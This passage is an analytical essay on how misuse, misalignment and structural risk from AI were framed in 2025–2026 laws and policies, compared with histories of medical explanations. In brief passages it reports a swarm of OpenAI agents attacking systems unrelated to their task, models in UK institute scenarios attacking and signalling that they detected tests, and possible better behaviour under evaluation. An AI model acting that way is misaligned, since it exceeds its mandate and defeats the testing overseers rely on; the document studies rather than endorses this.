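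On the same day, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It did not credit the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring because of some evidence the company had withheld from the public.

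The American government treated advanced models as a security matter. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials would see top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous goods out of the wrong hands, an aim that fits the misuse framing.

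All these events drew attention to what models can do and how they behave. Each also had a structural side that got less notice. OpenAI, for instance, was using agents internally before anyone could explain their behaviour. One could ask what pressure led the company to do so, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked about Uber's engineers.

### Did misuse and misalignment win because they can be tested?

Many people in the field would say that misuse and misalignment entered laws and policies because researchers can test for them and both have produced real incidents, while structural risk is hard to define precisely. The institutes, the company frameworks and the EU code support the point about testing, since each depends on tests of individual models. A regulator who wanted to add competition to the compulsory list would have trouble saying what a company should measure. Researchers could in principle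 find out whether companies shorten their safety tests when a competitor is about to release a model, but the companies keep most of the necessary records private.

Incidents cannot explain how the two framings got into law, though they may explain why attention grew in 2026. Loss of control was already on the agenda at Bletchley in 2023, where delegates agreed that current systems were "relatively easily controlled". The EU published its code in July 2025 and California passed its law that September, months before the cases of 2026. All of these texts include biological weapons, but the legislators had no AI-assisted attack to point to. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported that help from AI made no significant difference to whether 153 novices could complete a core set of laboratory tasks.

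Discrimination is a harder case for the explanation, because tests and incidents were not enough to keep it on the compulsory list. Researchers have measured it precisely for years, its victims have been documented since at least ProPublica's 2016 report on court software, and published classifications mention it more than any other risk. Yet it lost its place on the EU code's compulsory list and in the British institute's programme within about a month of each other.

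Severity explains some of this. A biological weapon could kill thousands of people in one event, whereas a biased hiring program harms people one at a time, so it is reasonable for a law on catastrophes to start with risks like biological weapons. But severity does not explain why concentration of power is optional, since a company or government that nobody could restrain might also do enormous harm. It probably helped that security agencies and companies already had staff to work on misuse and loss of control, and that both risks involve someone or something to blame, either a criminal or a faulty model. Stone's work on causal stories suggests that legislators need someone or something to blame.

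Misalignment is also harder to test for than its inclusion in the law suggests. When the UK institute replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. They could have attacked less because they had better values or because they were better at detecting tests. METR's reviewers had far more access than the public and still could not rule out misalignment. Being able to run tests has helped the framing spread, but the tests have not yet produced results that a regulator could rely on.

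So testability explains quite well why competition between developers stayed out of the definitions, and rather badly why discrimination was moved aside.

### The three framings and the five signs

| Sign | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official classifications | Compulsory in the EU code, central in both American laws | The same, as "loss of control" | A main category in the International AI Safety Report, examples only in the EU code |
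| Research money | Government testing and company safety teams | Private donors, company teams and some government testing | No total that can be compared with the others |
| Training | Largely in older fields such as computer security and biology | Dedicated programmes such as MATS | Scattered across economics, law and political science |
| Law or company policy | Duties to assess and report | Duties to assess and report | Common disclosure rules, but no duty to assess the risk itself |
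| Public belief | Widely feared | Familiar from warnings about extinction and rogue agents | Loss of jobs widely feared |

Misuse and misalignment are more prominent than structural risk in classifications and in law, and neither is ahead of the other. Misalignment has the most distinct system of training. It is unclear which framing receives the most research money, because nobody has counted funding for all three on the same basis and some spending may fit more than one. For example, a company that pays for a test of cyberattack skills may be studying both misuse and misalignment.

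No single framing dominates public opinion either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of American adults in August 2025, 77 percent worried that AI could be used to cause political chaos and 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. People can hold both fears, and no American definition of catastrophic risk includes permanent job loss. Competition itself made the news in the autumn of 2026, though partly because customers sued four companies over their leaders' support for slowing AI down.

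The American definitions may be hard to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which companies the law covers, and the department is not required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's new office, by contrast, may recommend any change to the RAISE Act in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028.

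## Structural risk: what it covers and what is lost when it is left out

The laws and company policies of 2025 mostly require developers to test what a single model could do if an attacker used it or if humans lost control of it. Some researchers argue that AI could do enormous harm even if every model passed such tests, because much depends on how companies, governments and workers respond to the technology. They disagree about how the harm would happen and how long it would take.

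### Institutions that no longer need people

Economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly, partly because they need people to keep them running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if AI removed that need. Its argument does not depend on any AI system disobeying its owner.

People influence institutions in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they do it without trying because institutions depend on their work. Cafés sell coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of economic output for over a century.

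If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most mental work, a company that insists on human judgement will lose business to one that doesn't, so even reluctant managers will hand over decisions. Some of the change will come before AI can do the work, because students who expect software to take over accounting have little reason to study it. As wages shrink, people will also lose their power as customers.

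Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens power over them even between elections. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, for example. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies to states that are funded by oil revenue and have less need to satisfy their citizens.

A problem in one institution can spread to another, sometimes because of the attempt to fix it. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their political influence. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

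The least certain step in the argument is that people who lose their economic usefulness will also lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that voting rights can protect people who contribute little to the economy, at least in countries that still need workers and officials.

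### Collapse without a takeover

The philosopher Toby Ord has defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an "accumulative" view, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society over time until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

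Suppose, for example, that an electricity grid has 20 percent spare capacity and its operators cut this by two percentage points a year to save money. In the first year, a heatwave that raises demand by 12 percent does no harm. After five years, spare capacity is down to 10 percent and the same heatwave causes a blackout. An investigator who looked only at the day of the blackout would blame the weather and miss the years of cuts.

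Kasirzadeh's example is an imagined 2040 in which faked videos have ruined public debate, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories design deadlier germs with AI. Surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. People who no longer believe the news, for instance, are less likely to follow health advice in an epidemic.

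This view could bring the safety and ethics fields closer together. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that the concerns of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that ethics researchers study could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears. But Kasirzadeh leaves others to set the critical thresholds for how much damage is too much. Without a threshold, a decade with no catastrophe would not count against the theory, because the damage might still be building up.

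*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, objects that both theories assume uninterrupted technological progress. The theories do depend on this, since people would keep much of their bargaining power if AI stalled before it could replace most workers. AI did not stall in 2026, but employers also have to adopt it, and that may take much longer.

### AI as an ordinary technology

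The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades, as they argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

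"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing products and using them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Users have good reason to be slow to adopt new tools where mistakes are dangerous. A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

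Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb shocks, over strict control of models. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also give an example of a rule that protects a whole system. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. These halt trading when prices move too fast, without anyone having to find a faulty program.

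| | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Institutions stop depending on people | Many harms weaken society until a shock brings it down | Familiar harms of new technology, such as inequality |
| Pace | Gradual throughout | Gradual, then sudden | Gradual, over decades |
| Main response | Preserve human influence in the economy, culture and the state | Find where harms reinforce each other and intervene there | Build resilience and regulate particular uses |

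Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that supervise it less to outcompete the others. Both could be right in different industries. A hospital that lets a program make unchecked decisions risks lawsuits and patients' deaths, but an advertising agency that does the same may save money without facing similar risks.

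Slow adoption gives the least protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research soon after they finish it. Dario Amodei, who was lead author on *Concrete Problems* in 2016 and now runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

### A six-week delay

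In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible.

Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. He was worried about the speed of progress and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

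Six days later, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

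Public statements of support may well not amount to an agreement. But the law has good reason to distrust rivals who agree to hold back, because they could be protecting their profits in the name of safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

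On 30 November Anthropic slowed down alone, which the plaintiffs allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

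Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the effect of Anthropic's delay on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. On that estimate, dangerous capabilities arrive one day later for every two to three weeks that Anthropic waits. The effect is small partly because the company's other research continues.

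Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would be much shorter than that.

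Competition further limits the effect of one company delaying alone. Suppose two companies would reach a dangerous ability on days 300 and 310, and that any company that pauses stops all work for 42 days.

| | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | Day 300 | Day 310 | Day 300 |
| Only the leader pauses | Day 342 | Day 310 | Day 310 |
| Both pause | Day 342 | Day 352 | Day 342 |

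If only the leader pauses, it gives up 42 days of work and first place, and the world gains ten days. If both pause, the world gains all 42 and the leader stays ahead. The plaintiffs call this kind of joint action illegal.

Testing either company's model would not reveal the problem. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack or deceives its overseers, but their results would be the same whether the nearest rival was ten days or two years behind. That gap is a feature of the industry, and it affects how long a company can spend on testing and repairs without losing its lead.

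The delay may still be worth much more than two or three days. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Both could benefit from six weeks of work whatever the rest of the industry does. Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practices. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce. It would work less well for a practice that would make a company lose its lead.

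### What a model-by-model view leaves out

Suppose a hundred insurance companies replace their claims staff with AI over ten years. Every model passes its tests and follows its instructions. By the end, thousands of people have lost their jobs, hardly anyone knows how to judge a disputed claim, and a company that wanted human staff again could not find them. None of this would count as a catastrophic risk under the American laws, because there is no single incident.

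A single developer could not have prevented it either. A developer that refused to sell to insurers would have lost the business to another developer, and an insurer that kept its staff would have had higher costs than its rivals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that, because no single system or event causes gradual loss of control, much of the work of managing it has to happen outside the model, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

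Someone who looks only at the model can recommend repairing it, restricting it or withdrawing it. A labour economist might suggest paying insurers to keep training claims staff, and a competition authority might ask whether all hundred companies depend on the same supplier. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of important decisions, and taxes on AI revenue to support human work. They expect such measures to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more it costs them, and a country that adopts the rules alone may fall behind.

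These remedies also require different knowledge. Kulveit and colleagues want economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists to work on the problem. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular entertainment and writing still comes mainly from people. An institute staffed by model testers is unlikely to collect such figures. If nobody starts collecting them early, later researchers will have no baseline.

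### Does one fear crowd out another?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

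The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the participants, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

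This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, but weaker evidence about structural risk as a whole, because job losses are easier to picture than a race between companies. Reading a few headlines is also different from seeing years of news coverage.

Research budgets may behave differently, because money is limited in a way that worry is not. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million on testing models and $2 million on the economics of AI. After alarming news, it triples its budget and spends $27 million on testing and $3 million on economics. The economists' share falls from 20 to 10 percent, but they receive $1 million more. Whether testing crowded them out depends on what the foundation would have given them otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers could estimate it by comparing funders that started testing programmes with similar funders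 that did not.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for the missing causal link and finds that investment in AI and talk of extinction grew together, but that ChatGPT could have caused both by attracting money and making powerful AI seem closer. It also finds that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, though they could do so without mentioning extinction.

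One framing can draw attention to another. The attack by OpenAI's agents was a case of misalignment, and it helped persuade Amodei to propose limits on the pace of the whole industry. But this drew attention only to the part of structural risk that makes misalignment worse. Slowing AI research would do little for claims staff who are losing their jobs to models that already exist.

### Is the category any use?

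People have used "structural risk" for a car crash, the outbreak of a world war, monopoly, unemployment and the gradual end of human influence. An official cannot tell from such a broad label what to do. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if replacing any one person would leave the danger about the same. This rules out some cases, but many remain. The best response is to drop the general label in practice and make narrower claims that researchers could check, such as that companies test less when a rival is close to a release.

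The category also overlaps with the other two. Kasirzadeh's imagined world is full of criminals and bioterrorists, so it is largely about misuse. A race between companies matters mostly because it may lead them to release models that are misaligned or easy to misuse, so one could call competition an aggravating factor rather than a separate risk. Similarly, a car crash may involve both a drunk driver and a badly designed junction. Police deal with the driver, but only someone who counts the crashes at that junction will learn that it needs rebuilding. The insurance example is harder to fit into the other categories, because nobody in it misuses a model and no model acts against its instructions.

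A more serious problem is that claims about structural risk are hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers do not yet know how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Some of the measures they propose are also ambiguous, such as tracking how complicated laws become, since laws were complicated long before AI.

Labour's share of the economy looks like a better test. If AI took over a large part of mental work and workers still received about 60 percent of output, that would cast serious doubt on the theory. But the answer might come late. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so good wages would not be very reassuring. Tests of AI models are imperfect too, but a tester can at least repeat them a month later.

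Many countries already have competition authorities, labour ministries and financial regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American regulators supervise medical devices, including those that use AI, and the circuit breakers show that regulators can learn from a failure. A better-funded labour ministry may do more to reduce many structural harms than a new AI institute would.

People can learn from a failure only if they are still able to correct it, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence that people could not reverse. Existing regulators also work within laws written for other problems. Antitrust law, for example, protects customers from rivals who agree to limit what they sell, and the suit against the four companies uses it to challenge a joint slowdown. An act of Congress slowing every American company would give the plaintiffs less to complain about, but it would not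 bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the two countries to negotiate.

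## How far the history of depression applies to AI risk

The remedies for structural risk lie mostly outside AI laboratories, just as the remedies implied by the social explanation of depression lay mostly outside the clinic. This is a handicap for both accounts, because specialists work in those places. The similarity does not show that AI policy is repeating the history of psychiatry, with misuse and misalignment in the place of the biomedical model, since two accounts can lose influence in similar ways for different reasons. Five things helped the biomedical model win, and only some of them have a close counterpart in AI.

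| What helped the biomedical model | Nearest counterpart in AI risk | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis of authority | Governments short of experts after ChatGPT | Differs |
| A countable unit, the diagnosis | Tests of a single model | Matches, though tests go out of date quickly |
| Allies with money | Donors, AI companies and security agencies | Matches in part, with the amounts unknown |
| Rules that pay for a category | Rules that attach duties to a category | Similar form, opposite incentive |
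| A simple public story | None that dominates | Differs so far |

### Five mechanisms compared

Psychoanalysts lost an authority they had held for decades. Harrington describes insurers' doubts, the failure of community care and attacks from political movements. Opponents of the Vietnam War accused psychiatrists in veterans' hospitals of hiding what the war was doing to soldiers, and feminists accused psychoanalysts of covering up the sexual abuse of children. No profession had comparable authority over AI risk. When governments began looking for experts after 2022, they found few established ones, and people who already had arguments, tests and trained staff were well placed to take the role. A crisis could still come if a model passed its tests and then did serious harm. The testers would then have to defend their authority much as the psychoanalysts did.

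The closest match is in what each field counts. Drug companies, regulators and insurers could count diagnoses of major depression, and AI companies and government institutes can count tests of individual models. Both measures leave out circumstances, such as a patient's lost job or a competitor's release date. But the criteria for depression have hardly changed since 1987, while a test of AI may be useful for less than a year. In April 2026 a model beat the UK institute's small practice network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest one. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem psychiatrists seldom have when they count symptoms.

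Money helped one explanation spread in both fields, but the funders had different interests. Drug companies sold the remedy the biomedical model recommended, so they gained whenever more people accepted the model. AI companies sell the product that creates the danger. An alarming account may help them by making their models seem powerful, or hurt them by bringing regulation. Private donors also funded research on misalignment years before it was useful to companies. Nobody has added up the money behind each framing, so its effect on the outcome is unknown.

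Both fields have rules that depend on how a category is defined, but the rules create opposite incentives. Insurers pay for the treatment of disorders, so psychiatrists and many patients gain from a broad definition of depression. The new AI laws impose duties and costs on companies for recognised risks, so companies gain from narrow definitions. The diagnosis of depression expanded until it covered more than a fifth of Americans at some time in their lives. The legal categories of AI risk seem more likely to stay narrow, although organisations that test models would get more work from broader ones.

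The phrase "chemical imbalance" gave the public both a cause of depression and a remedy. AI risk has no equivalent so far, since large majorities of Americans fear both political chaos and permanent job losses. One could still emerge, because "chemical imbalance" spread only after SSRIs arrived in the late 1980s, several years after DSM-III, and ChatGPT had been available for only four years at the end of 2026. But drug companies promoted this explanation in their advertising because they had a pill to sell, and AI companies have no comparable product for people who fear AI.

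### Where the comparison breaks down

The accounts of depression compete to explain one condition, while the AI framings describe different dangers. If losing her job explains most of Sally's depression, there is less reason to think her brain is faulty. But proof that criminals can use a model to break into networks does not make it less likely that a model will deceive its developer, or that competition will cut its testing short. Evidence for one AI framing therefore cannot refute another, though it can draw money and attention away from it.

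Overlooking a cause of depression also has different consequences from overlooking an AI risk. Psychiatrists who overlook one cause may still relieve a patient's depression, since an antidepressant can help someone whose depression began with unemployment. But a safeguard against terrorists using AI does nothing for a claims clerk who has been replaced by AI.

Psychiatrists can examine people who are depressed now, whereas the worst outcomes of AI have not happened. Navaie points out that safety researchers have to show that something will not happen, which takes far more evidence than showing what a model can do. A model that fails disastrously in 1 of every 1,000 uses still has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 random tests in a row. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and even those prove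 little if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie offers this figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers have no long record of failures to calculate their own from.

Researchers could later find evidence of the serotonin hypothesis's mistakes in trials and gene studies, but a mistaken account of AI risk might go uncorrected until a disaster happens.

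Drug companies had a conflict of interest because they paid for research on their own products, but they did not create depression. AI companies pay for safety research, build the systems that researchers study, and decide how much outsiders may see. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews computer models of scientific communities, including some in which one group reads everybody's research but keeps its own private. The secretive group tends to reach the truth more often, because the others have less evidence and so spend longer testing poor options, and it learns from their results. If AI companies work this way, the public will understand the risk less accurately than the companies do. METR, for instance, lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring partly because of evidence that the public could not see.

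The evidence on AI also changes within months. By the time researchers published their trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory, companies had released newer models. This speed makes it harder for one framing to dominate a field for 40 years on old evidence. It also makes rules that are slow to change more dangerous, because a definition written in 2025 may fit the AI of 2028 badly.

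### Choosing a case because the winner disappointed

Depression makes an effective warning because the serotonin hypothesis failed its tests and because Insel, who had directed much of the research, admitted that it had done little for patients. It is a biased choice for the same reasons. Suppose a hundred explanations came to dominate their fields with help from money, rules and simple stories, and 80 of them later proved right. A writer looking for a warning would pick one of the other 20, and readers would learn to distrust all hundred.

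The proportion of dominant explanations that turn out to be right is unknown, but some, such as the oncogene theory, proved largely right. Two more cases from medicine help show which parts of the history of depression are unusual.

### Stomach ulcers: a newcomer wins

In the mid-twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, often together with stress. Few suspected bacteria. Dorer, Talarico and Salama (2009) explain in *Helicobacter pylori's Unconventional Role in Health and Disease* that researchers thought the stomach was too acidic for more than a few microbes. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a patient's stomach, and he and Barry Marshall later argued that these bacteria caused ulcers. When colleagues doubted this, Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers replicated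 their findings, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The bacterial explanation of ulcers replaced one that had working treatments and decades of research behind it. Acid-reducing drugs controlled ulcers, but the symptoms usually came back when patients stopped taking them. Unlike biological psychiatrists in 1980, supporters of the bacterial explanation had a cause that other laboratories could see under a microscope and that led to a cure.

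Scientists had first seen bacteria in stomachs in the nineteenth century, however, so the evidence took a long time to prevail. People usually blame the delay on Eddy Palmer, an American specialist who examined 1,180 people and reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria. Palmer had used a stain that shows these microbes poorly. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this explanation by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers had evidently dropped the idea of a bacterial cause before Palmer published.

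Doctors had some good reasons to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons could also treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which made acid look like the root cause, just as the first antidepressants made a chemical shortage look like the cause of depression. The case therefore suggests that good evidence can overturn a dominant account, but also that a field can abandon a correct idea for sensible reasons.

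### Alzheimer's disease: the argument continues

According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of the protein amyloid beta in the brain drives Alzheimer's disease. This hypothesis started with much better evidence than the serotonin hypothesis, because mutations that affect amyloid cause a rare inherited form of the disease. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, adds that amyloid was an attractive target for drugs and that researchers could eventually measure it in living people with brain scans. Much of the drug industry adopted the same strategy of reducing or removing it. Yassine asks whether researchers moved too quickly from the inherited form to the far more common form that begins late in life. Campaigners for the biomedical model made a similar leap when they extended an argument about schizophrenia to depression.

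Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* reports on a review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The drugs removed amyloid, but their effects on mental decline were absent or trivial, and they probably increased swelling and bleeding in the brain. The reviewers recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms.

Critics replied that the review had combined seven drugs, most of which had failed in trials. Only two of the 17 studies tested the drugs now in use, lecanemab and donanemab, and Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer's drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* says those two show robust benefit. Cassella (2026), in *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*, reports that the 2026 World Alzheimer Report also credits new drugs with modestly slowing early decline. The failed drugs are relevant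 to whether removing amyloid is a good strategy in general, but averaging their results with those of better drugs can hide the better drugs' effects.

Nobody can know whether the industry's concentration on amyloid delayed a more effective treatment, because there is no way to observe what the same money would have produced elsewhere. Amyloid may be a better comparison for AI than serotonin, because misuse and misalignment, like amyloid, have real evidence behind them. A field can spend too much on one strategy even when it has good reason to start there.

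### How a field can give up on the better option

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to introduce a mathematical argument for continuing to pursue minority approaches. In his model, each scientist chooses between two methods, such as two treatments, and always uses the one that currently looks better. Scientists learn about a method only when somebody uses it. They share results with some or all of their colleagues and revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

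A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Every doctor knows that an old treatment works for 50 percent of patients. A new one works for 55 percent, but nobody knows that yet. Each doctor starts with a Beta(2,2) distribution over the new treatment's success rate, which is equivalent to having seen two successes and two failures. The doctors therefore estimate its success rate at 2/4, or 50 percent, and are willing to try it.

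One doctor gives the new treatment to ten patients, and it works for four. Everyone who hears of this adds the four successes and ten trials to the earlier counts, so the estimate becomes (2 + 4)/(4 + 10) = 6/14, or about 0.43. The new treatment now looks worse than the old one. If all the doctors have heard the result, they all return to the old treatment, so nobody collects more data on the new one or discovers the mistake. Such bad luck is common, since a treatment that works for 55 percent of patients will work for four or fewer out of ten about 26 percent of the time.

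Now suppose there are ten doctors and only two colleagues hear the result. The other seven still think the treatments are equally good. If each of them tries the new one on ten patients, together they should get about 38 or 39 successes in 70 trials. Once everyone shares their results, the estimated success rate rises to about 0.53, and the doctors keep using the better treatment.

In Zollman's simulations, groups that communicated less took longer to agree but were more often right. Stubbornness had a similar effect. A doctor who starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 24 successes and 20 failures would lower the estimate only from 0.55 to 0.52 after the same bad result, and would carry on. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly informed could fail to agree. Zollman concluded that a field needs disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test each option and then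 ends.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and options of nearly equal merit. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the benefit disappeared once the better option had a success rate of 0.525, against 0.50 for the other. The example of the doctors depends on the first doctor treating only ten patients. With 1,000 patients, the chance that the new treatment would look worse would be under one in a thousand.

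Isolation also slows researchers down. Groups of 100 researchers who shared everything reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in which each researcher talked to only two neighbours always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and her colleagues prefer other remedies, such as larger samples and researchers who keep testing both options. They accept that a field needs a period of disagreement, as was the case in every model they discussed.

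Radomski and colleagues weaken the argument in another way. If the bacterial idea had almost no followers left by 1954, Palmer's study cannot have spread through the field and led researchers to abandon the idea. The model would then lose its best-known historical example, and they doubt that a replacement will be easy to find.

The model still describes part of what happened with depression, where cuts to social research helped keep the evidence for social causes thin. It fits the contest between framings of AI risk poorly, because the framings are not rival treatments for one problem and nobody can count successes against a catastrophe that has not happened. It fits research within a single framing better. For example, researchers comparing two ways of detecting deception in an AI system can run repeated trials, and they could easily drop the better method after a few bad results.

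### Money for minority approaches

Wu and O'Connor suggest that public funders should spend most of their money on the most promising approaches and smaller amounts on others. This follows a standard strategy for playing several slot machines, which is to usually play the one that has paid best but occasionally try another. Where experts disagree about what is promising, a funder could reject the weakest proposals and hold a lottery among the rest. Individual scientists have little reason to take on unpromising projects themselves, since these may bring them no credit even if the results help everyone else.

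The evidence for this proposal comes from computer models rather than trials with real funders. Minority research can also do harm. Tobacco companies paid for studies of asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease, and an AI company could pay for research that makes every danger look uncertain. Whoever controls a reserve fund should therefore be independent of the industry.

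In AI, such a fund could pay for the early figures on jobs and company decisions that Kulveit and colleagues want. But public funders can coordinate only the research they pay for. Wu and O'Connor also want industry to share its private research, perhaps after a delay so that companies still have a reason to do the research. For structural risk, such sharing might achieve more than a reserve fund, because the companies hold most of the records on how competition affects their testing.

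### Recording context and revising on schedule

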